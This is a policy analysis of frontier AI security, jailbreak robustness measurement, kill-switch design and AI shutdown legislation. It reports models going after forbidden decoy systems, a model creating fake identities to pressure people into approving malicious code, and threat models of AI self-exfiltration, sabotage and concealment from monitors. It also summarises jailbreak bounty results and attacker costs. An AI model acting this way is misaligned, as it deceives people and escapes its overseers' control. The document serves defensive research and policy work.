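The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) contains security commitments for developers of the most capable models. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects, so each company largely decides whether to prepare for attacks by states. The code lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, restricted access and checks by outside experts. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems, or to sabotage its developer's work, as an insider threat. The commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

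METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn this chapter of the code into a company policy, though METR warns that the example may not fully comply.

### The AI as an insider

An AI company may have no choice but to let a model with expert hacking skills write code and run experiments on its internal systems, even though the model could use those skills to breach the company's security. The model is also the asset that the company most needs to protect.

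On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With suitable tools and without human direction, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but Fortune (2026) reports that it is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was.

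Two other findings concern how models use these skills. OpenAI gave models difficult tasks and tested whether they would go after forbidden systems, some of them decoys. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of comparable tests, while Astra stayed within its task, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

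Astra's result is encouraging, but a hundred tests without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%, and a model skilled at finding security flaws may be good at recognising a decoy. A security plan shouldn't depend on that result. It is safer to assume that the model might do whatever its skills and access allow.

RAND's scale doesn't fit this threat well. It groups insiders with criminal gangs in OC3, because an ordinary disgruntled employee has access but limited skill. A Critical model might combine an employee's access with the hacking skill of a much higher class. It can also work in large numbers. The July 2026 tests involved about 1,200 agents, which is roughly the headcount of an OC5 operation. However, the agents didn't have a state's spies, infrastructure or years of preparation.

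Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider. Their draft contains no measures specifically against it, but they expect the defences against states to help. One such defence is to run the AI's experiments outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The model can then write and run research code, but that code has no direct access to any weights, including the model's own.

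Other defences against insiders need changing when the insider is an AI:

- A background check tells an employer something about a person's past conduct. The nearest equivalent for a model is its test record, which starts again whenever the developer retrains it.
- Two-person authorisation needs two people. Two agents that run on the same model may share the same fault, so their approvals aren't independent. After the Mythos finding, a company should also confirm that each approver is a real employee, preferably face to face for the most dangerous operations.
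- Monitoring has to work at the model's speed. A human spy might copy files for months, while an agent can try thousands of doors in an hour.
- The systems that watch the AI shouldn't accept code or settings from it without independent review.

These defences have to be in place before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The Future of Life Institute would require the proof only before deployment, and by then a model like Astra would have had months to probe its surroundings.

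### The stop channel is a target too

A remote kill switch lets a short message shut down an important service. An enemy who gained control of it could switch off a rival country's AI systems during a crisis, or block a shutdown during an attack, without having to get past any other defence.

Suppose five officials each hold a key to the switch. Each key has a 1% chance per year of falling into hostile hands, and each official has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes at night. The two designs below differ only in how many keys it takes to stop the system.

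| Keys needed | Chance per year that an enemy can order a stop | Chance that officials can't order one within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The second key makes a hostile shutdown about 50 times less likely but a failure to stop in an emergency about 13 times more likely. Thiergart and colleagues build their draft on official American guidance, which similarly advises organisations to consider the risks of two-person control where safety requires an immediate response.

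A reasonable compromise is to require more keys when a false stop would do more damage. One person could pause a test, but shutting down a public service would require two people. Restarting should always require two, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to repair than a premature restart.

SL5 forbids outside connections, but a national authority that wants to stop a model remotely needs some way in. One answer is a hardware link that carries data only into the laboratory. A thief could not use it to take the weights out, and if it accepted only a short signed order in a fixed format, an intruder would have very little to exploit. The authority would then need another way to confirm that the model had stopped, such as an inspector on site. It could also telephone the staff, but that works only if the company cooperates.

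The kill switch should also have no power except to stop the system. With administrator access to every server, it could remove any program that blocked a shutdown, but an attacker who captured it could read the weights, alter the model or erase the logs. A switch that only withholds permission to run is less reliable in an emergency, but an attacker who captures it can only cause an outage. The same reasoning counts against a remote command to delete the weights, because a single forged command could destroy them permanently.

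An outage can help a thief, because engineers trying to restore a hospital's service may connect an unapproved laptop or suspend a data limit to save time. RAND's SL5 addresses this by putting security ahead of availability. It bars staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Hospitals would therefore have to accept longer outages, which is another reason for them to keep a fallback.

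### What inspectors could verify

Audits check whether a laboratory has the required controls. Auditors can count the people with access, read the logs and check that two people approved each copy of the weights. They can't easily find an unrecorded copy, and RAND notes that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system.

In **penetration tests**, hired experts try to break in. RAND would have them also try to get the weights out. If they fail, the test shows only that the system withstood that much effort. Ten experts working for eight weeks put in about a year and a half of labour. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over two years puts in 2,000 years, more than a thousand times as much, and may also bribe employees or tamper with equipment before delivery, which hired testers usually can't do.

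Attestation can show that a chip is running approved software, but not that the software is safe. Thiergart and colleagues describe attacks that extract data by combining several individually authorised operations, and they found no defence against this in current chips. They also want laboratories to test a sample of new chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work as the manufacturer describes.

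**Formally verified components** offer the strongest evidence, but they cover the smallest part of the system. The device that limits outgoing data is a good candidate for verification because its job is as simple as that of the water tank controller. Engineers could prove that no more than 100 gigabytes pass through it in any 24 hours, whatever the AI or an intruder sends. The proof would hold against any class of attacker who had to send data through the device. It wouldn't rule out a second cable missing from the building's plans or an employee carrying out a disk.

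## What robustness to malicious use means and how it is measured

Robustness to malicious use is the degree to which a system withholds serious help from people who try to use it for harm. Cybersecurity keeps outsiders away from a model's weights, but someone who wants help with a weapon or a hacking attack may not need the weights, because he can open an account and ask. The Future of Life Institute would require a formal proof of this robustness for AGI, but its standards don't define it or say which users and harms the proof must cover.

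### Which harms, which users and how much help

Whether a system counts as robust depends on who is attacking it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a threat model for a company that sells access to an AI assistant. Their attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count his project as an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it. A similar specification might require that a person with no training in microbiology and less than $30,000, who spends up to 100 hours trying to evade the safeguards, get no more help towards a biological weapon than he could get elsewhere.

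Changing any part of that sentence can change the result. A system that withstands a novice for 100 hours may fail against an expert in an afternoon. But an expert also needs less help, so that failure may add less danger than a failure against a novice would.

The help an attacker could get elsewhere is hard to measure. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as the advantage that a strong model with safeguards gives an attacker over a weaker model that refuses nothing. If the attacker completes 30% of a set of malicious tasks with the weak model and 50% with the strong one, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The uplift is zero if the strong model helps only with tasks that the weak one can already do, even if its answers look alarming.

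This distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said it then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers defeated a safeguard but gained roughly zero uplift. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report can check it by running the same tests.

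A company could also abuse the choice of baseline. Suppose two rival models give equally dangerous help. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other offers, so both models pass and the help stays available. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at what people can do without any frontier model.

### Refusals, accuracy and break-ins

A model may refuse a blunt question but answer the same question in disguise, so refusing bad requests doesn't necessarily make it robust. Some failures to refuse are also harmless, such as telling a would-be poisoner which cleaning products are toxic, because that information is already on the warning label.

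In most of engineering, robustness means working accurately on unusual inputs, such as a road sign covered in snow. Malicious use is different because an attacker studies the system and tries again. Accuracy on unusual inputs can even help the attacker, since some jailbreaks make the model less accurate as well as disrupting its safeguards, and a model that handled those inputs better would give the attacker better answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one kind of attack and 49% under another.

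Cybersecurity is separate too, because it deals with people who break in. A developer could do well at either cybersecurity or robustness to malicious use while failing at the other.

### Layers of defence

Developers combine several safeguards, because each has a known weakness.

| Layer | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights | A user can supply the knowledge himself |
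| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Disguised requests may get through |
| Classifiers | Smaller models check requests and answers, and block harmful ones | They miss some attacks and block some innocent users |
| Account checks | Verify who users are, and ban those who keep making suspicious requests | Users may have false or stolen identities |
| Monitoring and repair | Finds new jailbreaks and retrains the safeguards against them | The harm may come before the repair |

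In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the police. The company pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might spend. It retrains the assistant and the classifiers on new attacks every 24 hours.

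Most of these layers are outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general release and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A certificate of robustness therefore has to name a particular service, because the same weights can be used in services with different safeguards.

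### The classifiers of 2025

The best-documented measurements began with classifiers that Anthropic published in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. They used a language model to turn the list into many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

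They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with most of the steps in a long project. The help has to be specific enough to follow, and it has to be reliable because he can't check the science himself.

In the main test, 183 active participants spent two months attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for prizes of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant's apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it.

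That prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system with this low refusal rate is therefore not the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking.

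Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test favored attackers in that they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic made no repairs during the week, but real attackers can take longer than a week.

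### A billion requests

Error rates this low can still produce many mistakes, because almost nobody who uses a popular service is planning an attack. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, each from a different person. Its filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of innocent ones, which is close to the figures for Anthropic's improved version. The filter stops 950 attackers and lets 50 get their answer, while wrongly blocking about four million innocent requests.

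Only about one blocked request in 4,200 is malicious, so a block is very weak evidence against the person who made the request. Spending five minutes reviewing each blocked request would take about 170 years of full-time work. Reducing the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05% would leave 500,000 innocent requests blocked and raise the malicious share to about one in 530, still far too low to justify calling the police.

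The 95% figure also applies to a single request, and the 950 people can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about half of them will get through within another 14 tries. The filter therefore depends on the account checks to limit how often someone can try.

Counting blocks per account helps with both problems. If each of an innocent user's requests has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance that the filter blocks three or more out of twenty is about one in 14,000. Someone who keeps sending malicious requests will reach three blocks almost at once. But wrongful blocks aren't independent. The filter may block most of a virologist's or security engineer's work in a morning, which would make them look much more like an attacker than the average user does.

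### Cheaper classifiers with fewer false alarms

Anthropic's later system addresses the extra computation and the wrongful blocks by checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little computation monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second check. This check uses more computation and examines the request and the answer together. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic and adds about 1% to the computation required.

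Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack four versions of the classifiers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
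| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with the internal detector | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Jailbreak rates are trending down, but they are based on few jailbreaks. The newest system failed once in 198,000 attempts, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 24 per million, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be roughly a 15% chance of the newest having such a low share of the failures. The attempts also aren't independent, because testers learn from what almost worked. The reductions in cost and wrongful blocks are much better established than the gain in robustness.

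Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in over 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody found one for the two-stage system without the internal detector during its bounty programme either, but expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long it takes an expert

Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, mainly compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The testers needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older model, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort.

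These times measure how readily the model complies. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this isn't the same as risk, because an answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The Institute also expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who leads the testers, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, partly because companies have put the most work into biology. More capable models aren't automatically safer. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in data from a public competition. A capable model may even be easier to misuse if it understands requests that a weaker classifier doesn't.

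More recent results suggest that jailbreaking a well-defended model still typically takes several hours. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, the model's system card says that the British testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch.

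### What it costs in dollars

Hours of expert time are hard to compare across testers, so FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, measures robustness by what it costs to find a jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote software that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. They estimated how much an attacker with this software would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

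Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost the researchers $58 across all the domains they tested, and $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000.

This is a better basis for comparison than a company's description of its own safeguards, but $14,000 isn't necessarily the lowest price. An expert who charges $200 an hour and needs six hours costs $1,200. FAR.AI acknowledges that its main figures are based on a low-effort attacker, and that a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

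The first attacker's cost is also a poor guide for regulators to what later attackers will spend. Once someone has spent $14,000 and posted the result online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer repairs the fault. A measure of attackers' costs is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how long repairs take.

If one service refuses an attacker, they can also try another. Raising the price of Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would matter a great deal for help that only Fable 5 can give, but would do little about a request that Grok 4.5 can answer equally well for $58.

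### Knowledge with good and bad uses

A security engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's software may send the same request as a criminal. A better classifier won't solve this problem, because it can't distinguish the two purposes from identical words.

Anthropic built what it calls a safety margin into Fable 5 by blocking many requests that were probably innocent, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only fairly harmless material. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming work. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also describes a middle option, in which the company lets some requests through and monitors them.

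Blocking cybersecurity requests can also weaken security, since an engineer who gets no answer may leave a weakness that a criminal finds by other means. Checking who is asking is more promising. If a hospital can prove its identity, the AI company can give it help that it refuses to strangers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This makes trusted accounts worth stealing, so robustness to misuse then depends on the customers' cybersecurity.

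The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with fewer innocent uses are easier to defend. A regulator could reasonably demand much more robustness against requests for nerve agents than against requests to find software bugs, because a strict filter on nerve agents inconveniences very few people.

### A harmful task in harmless parts

An attacker can also divide a project into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* considers an attacker who has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that refuses nothing but can't complete the hardest tasks. The attacker gains by asking the strong model only for help that seems harmless. Each answer may comply with the developer's rules, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss the misuse.

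The developer has to look for patterns across many requests. That means keeping records for longer and analysing them, which takes some privacy away from innocent users. This monitoring doesn't work if the attacker spreads his questions over several accounts or companies.

A specification that lists forbidden answers therefore misses this kind of misuse. An inspector could measure it by giving two groups of testers the same safe stand-in for a harmful project. Both groups can use a weak model, but only one can also use the guarded model. The difference in their success rates is the uplift from the guarded model, whether or not that model broke a rule.

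### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these layers, as theft does. The UK AI Security Institute adds that the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Filtering training data is the layer of protection most likely to survive retraining, although the attacks that models resisted in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* used little compute. The UK AI Security Institute later called such results early evidence, and said it was still unclear how precisely filtering could remove harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, or how well it would work in practice.

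Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on a few pathogens and still have a good general assistant, although it will be less useful to vaccine developers. Hacking relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably ruin the model's programming ability.

A fair test of an open-weight model, unlike a test of a chatbot, would give the testers the weights, a computing budget and permission to retrain the model on whatever the developer left out of its training data. The test would again measure the attacker's cost, which in this case is mostly for chips and data.

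Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, strong safeguards on it still give hospitals, software companies and governments those months to prepare before an open model may have the same ability. The institute calls this period an adaptation buffer.

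### What a certifier could sign

If "robust" means that no jailbreak exists, a certifier should currently refuse every frontier system. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. A regulator can still get a yes-or-no answer by setting a limit on risk and asking whether the system stays below it.

Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate risk from the time that safeguards add to an attacker's project. Testers measure the added time, and experts estimate how many people would persist that long. Suppose 100 novices a year start a project that needs 40 answers. Without safeguards, an assistant gives each novice two useful answers a day, so the project takes 20 days. With safeguards, each answer takes an extra day of evasion, so the project takes 60 days. If half the novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, and 2% of those who finish succeed, the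 safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attacks from one a year to 0.2.

If there would be 0.1 attacks a year without the assistant, the guarded assistant adds another 0.1, or one every ten years. If each attack does $10 billion of damage, the added attacks have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. The testers can't decide whether the public should accept that cost in exchange for the assistant's benefits, so a government has to set the limit.

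The same model also estimates how long a developer has to make repairs. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assume that someone releases a universal jailbreak while the service is running. The risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need time to carry out their projects, so a developer who responds within a month would act in time. They acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain numbers. It also doesn't fit harms that need only a few answers or can happen within days, and it assumes that the assistant adds no significant risk by helping experts.

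With those limits in mind, a certifier could sign a statement that records:

- the exact service and model version, the harms covered, and the baseline for help available elsewhere
- the testers' skill, hours and budget, and everything they managed to extract
- the share of innocent requests that the service blocks, so that a company can't pass by refusing everything
- how quickly the developer must repair a reported jailbreak
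- the date on which the certificate expires

The repair deadline needs an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, and Anthropic says none exists. Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. An outside body should probably apply them. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, choose their own timetables and don't promise to act. He runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

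Engineers might formally prove that no answer reaches a user without passing through the classifier, and that the text stops as soon as the classifier flags it. Such a proof would have ruled out the software fault in Anthropic's 2025 test. It wouldn't establish that the classifier recognises every dangerous answer, because nobody has formally defined what counts as a dangerous answer.

Clymer and colleagues would keep testing for as long as the service runs, because attackers find new methods and other tools improve. A certificate should therefore lapse early if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or if someone publishes a jailbreak and the developer does not fix it by the deadline.

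## How laws and bills have written these requirements

No government requires a certificate of this kind, and none has adopted the Future of Life Institute's four requirements as a set. Legislators have taken up some of them, most often the kill switch, and applied them to the largest developers. Some laws and bills only require a company to be able to stop its system. Others would let an official order a stop, under conditions that vary from one text to another.

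### California's vetoed bill and the law that replaced it

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the institute's cap. Before training such a model, the developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and any copies of the model and its derived versions that it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model wouldn't have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded.

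The bill also required reasonable protection against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated attackers. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. The damage could come from a user's attack or from the model's own conduct, so the bill covered malicious use and, less directly, controllability. The bill is probably as close as any legislature has come to requiring all four specifications. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the bill's requirements.

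As evidence, SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol, checked every year by an outside auditor. The bill's standard of "reasonable care" is one that courts usually apply after something has gone wrong, by comparing what the company did with what a careful company would have done. It doesn't set a limit on risk or require a proof of safety. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, considered the bill modest by the standards of other industries, because companies would have been liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

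Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but not a kill switch. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they must also comply with the framework they publish. But each company writes its own framework and can limit its obligations by promising little. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

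Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the threshold is high, since most reportable incidents involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The version the California Legislature passed also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Illinois and New York have similar laws.

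### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American text on shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

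The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Suppose a company releases a model in September 2026 and earns $2 billion from it by December. It earned nothing from that model in 2025, so on a literal reading the bill wouldn't cover the model until January 2027. By then the company may have released a better one, which would also be exempt at first. A model that a company uses only on its own premises never meets the test.

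The Department of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps. It would have to redefine the covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and again every year. It could, for example, count revenue from all of a company's models together. It would also have to consider how a company makes a system's weights available, which might allow it to cover open-weight developers.

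### What the companies would have to be able to do

Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as risky
- shut down the system

Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't mention training. It doesn't define shutting down either, so a company could stop serving a model to customers while it trained the next version from the same weights and argue that it had complied.

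Milder measures matter because officials can justify them on weaker evidence, but they are less certain to be required. Although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the ability to reduce a system's computing power or disable individual capabilities as a requirement, under the bill the department only has to *consider* requiring these. The same applies to the ability to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

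Congress would also leave the hard engineering questions to the department. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown, no minimum share of copies it must stop and no schedule of drills. One company might stop its agents in 35 seconds and another in a day, and both would satisfy the statute unless the department's rule set a limit. The rule is due 90 days after enactment, but the voluntary standards on how to shut down a system are not due until 180 days after enactment. Companies might therefore have to comply for three months before the department publishes its advice on how to do so.

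### When the government could step in

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens within structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
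- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Examples of the last include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm. An agent that hides one action from monitoring software would be enough, which makes sense if the aim is to intervene before a disaster. But the definition of lost control is very broad. If a customer persuades a bank's chatbot to write limericks, the chatbot is arguably pursuing a goal that the bank didn't intend. Companies must report every covered incident within 15 days, so a popular service might have to send the department thousands of reports like this, and the few important ones would be hard to find.

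An order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident, which should protect the bank's chatbot from a shutdown. But the department can act only after an incident has occurred. Strong evidence that a model is about to help someone attack a power grid wouldn't by itself justify an emergency order. Officials would have to find that the model had already concealed something, ignored a shutdown instruction or met another part of the definition.

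### From the order to the court

The secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency explains, the bill wouldn't give officials access to the company's servers or a switch of their own.

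The company would also have to preserve the weights, which rules out deleting them at least at first, keep the operating records, notify the people affected where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify compliance through audits, operating data or inspections, and report to Congress. The bill explicitly requires no other inspection of a switch, and this one comes after an emergency.

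A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department must decide within five days, and if it doesn't reply, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The owner of a model that earns $500 million a year, the least that the bill covers, would lose about $1.4 million a day, or nearly $10 million if the request and answer took the full seven days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require the department to lift one when the danger has passed.

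Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The lower fine would exceed the daily revenue of the smallest covered business. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would take in $137 million a day, so paying $20 million a day might cost it less than obeying. The government would therefore depend on another clause, which lets the attorney general seek a court order that would be riskier for the company to defy.

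Under the bill, a failure to comply that results from a technical defect also doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired the switch within that time. A court might limit the exception to minor faults.

### Would it have applied in June and July 2026?

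The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government probably could not have used the bill in either case.

The July break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both facts could put it outside the bill. On the first, the government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of structured testing, as work in a controlled environment, and that the agents were no longer in one once they had reached another company's servers. The second would be harder to answer, because the bill requires that the company offer the system to others.

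In June, the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. It could do so even if nobody had caused any damage, and the researchers were testing the model. Unless officials knew of something worse, they would not have had a covered incident under Lieu's bill. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop these models, but the department might still need that law if his bill passes.

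Congress could answer both objections without much difficulty by covering models in internal use, limiting the testing exception to events that stay inside the test, and allowing temporary orders when an incident is imminent.

### The other federal bills

On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

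The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write guidelines on how organisations should discover and control the AI agents in their networks. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the guidelines would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding whether that is an accepted use. This would be useful for a company that can't name the owner of an agent on its network. But because they are only guidelines, they would not oblige organisations to have a kill switch or to show that it works. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 9 September, and it was introduced on 15 September, according to ITPro.

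There are also two AI Emergency Button Acts. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to pass one by a fast-track procedure, leaving only the slower ordinary route. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other on 24 September, arguing that people must remain in control of complex AI systems. These bills and the Stop Rogue AI Act will also lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

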